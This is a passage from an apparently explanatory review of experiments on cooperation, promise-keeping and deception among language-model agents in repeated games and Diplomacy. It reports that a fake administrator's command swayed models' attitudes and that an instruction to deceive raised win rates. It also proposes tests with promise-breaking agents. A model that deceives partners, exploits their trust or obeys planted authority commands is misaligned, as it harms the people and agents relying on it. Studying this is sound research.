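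The main measure was how often a player switched actions from one round to the next. Averaged over all 96 combinations, messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. They made play significantly more stable in 71 combinations and less stable in five. The table also shows how often the models cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
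|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 44% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 48% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 72% | 82% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 70% | 80% |

Much of the average effect comes from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they usually alternated between A and B from round to round, even in Harmony, where A is always better. They may just have tended not to repeat their last answer. Messages largely stopped the alternation.

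The content of the messages explains only part of the effect. The researchers replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated sentences, such as "Grass is green", and recalculated how likely the models were to switch. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, and the unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, the reductions were 4.4 and 4.8 points. The study measures only whether players keep choosing the same action, not how often they did what their messages said, so stable play isn't evidence of honesty.

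Three differences help explain why unenforced talk did so much better here than in DeepMind's experiments:

Each pair of models played ten rounds together without knowing when the game would end, and each model could see everything both had done. DeepMind's agents also dealt with each other repeatedly, but the Baseline Negotiators ignored past breaches, so repetition did not protect them.

The payoffs in Stag Hunt and Harmony give a player no reason to mislead a partner that will choose A, because both players do best when they both choose A. Partners in Diplomacy, by contrast, always have some conflict of interest. But payoffs can't explain the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where models that could send messages cooperated 82% of the time. Against a partner that cooperated at that rate whatever the player did, a player would average 4.28 points per round by always defecting and only 2.46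 by always cooperating.

Training is probably the most important difference between the general-purpose language models and DeepMind's Conditional Deviator. The models had learned to continue text and follow instructions, and nothing made them calculate the most profitable action in each round, as the Conditional Deviator does. They cooperated more when they could talk, but none of them was looking for chances to exploit a partner's trust, although a model that did could have done well.

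Language models' training also exposes them to a kind of manipulation that DeepMind's agents don't face. In an experiment in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked about as often as the best of the other methods, but shifted the powers' attitudes more than twice as far. A formal contract can't include a command like this because it contains only restrictions on moves.

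### Contracts, reputation and punishment

Stronger language models may be less cooperative than the small ones that Lorè and colleagues tested. *CoopEval* reports that six recent models consistently defected in four social dilemmas when they played each game only once and had no way to make agreements. The researchers then tested four ways of encouraging cooperation:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and remember what happened.
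- Reputation: players change partners each round and can see a new partner's past behaviour.
- Mediation: players can let a third party choose their action, and everyone knows in advance how it will choose.
- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

All four mechanisms can in theory sustain outcomes that are better for everyone than mutual defection, but contracts and mediation worked best in practice. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when players' partners varied. The models often explained their decisions in terms of self-interest, which suggests that many cooperated because the rules made it worthwhile.

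*CoopEval* also simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, and cooperation increased with these mechanisms in place. This is encouraging, because the Learned Deviator's small advantage in DeepMind's experiments suggested that patient cheats might slowly spread. But *CoopEval*'s contracts make payments automatically, so they are more like DeepMind's original binding contracts than the ones deviators could break.

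There is less relevant evidence about punishment. Small models punished generous players in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, but the games involved no promises, so the study doesn't show whether the threat of punishment would make models keep them.

These studies therefore retest only some of DeepMind's findings:

| DeepMind's finding | Closest test on language models | Retested? |
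|---|---|---|
| Agents that can negotiate win more often than silent ones | O'Neill and colleagues prevented an agent from negotiating, and it won less often | Yes, in a different game |
| Agents that break unenforced contracts win more often than those that keep them | An instruction to deceive raised an agent's win rate in the same game | Partly, because an agent can deceive without breaking an agreement |
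| Refusing to deal with known cheats reduces their advantage | *CoopEval* shows players their partners' past behaviour | Partly, because the models weren't designed to break agreements |
| A majority of punishing agents makes cheating unprofitable | Small models could punish each other in a game without promises | No |
| An agent tuned against punishers saves its betrayals for late in the game | None of these studies tuned an agent in this way | No |

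Researchers could run some of the missing tests with the program from *Democratizing Diplomacy*, since a 24-billion-parameter model can finish a full game for about $1. They could tell some copies of a model to keep every promise and others to break promises whenever they expect to gain, then compare how often each type wins. They could test both of DeepMind's defences by adding some copies that refuse to deal with cheats and others that attack cheats. If the models confirmed each deal in a fixed format, researchers could also check for breaches without a judge model.
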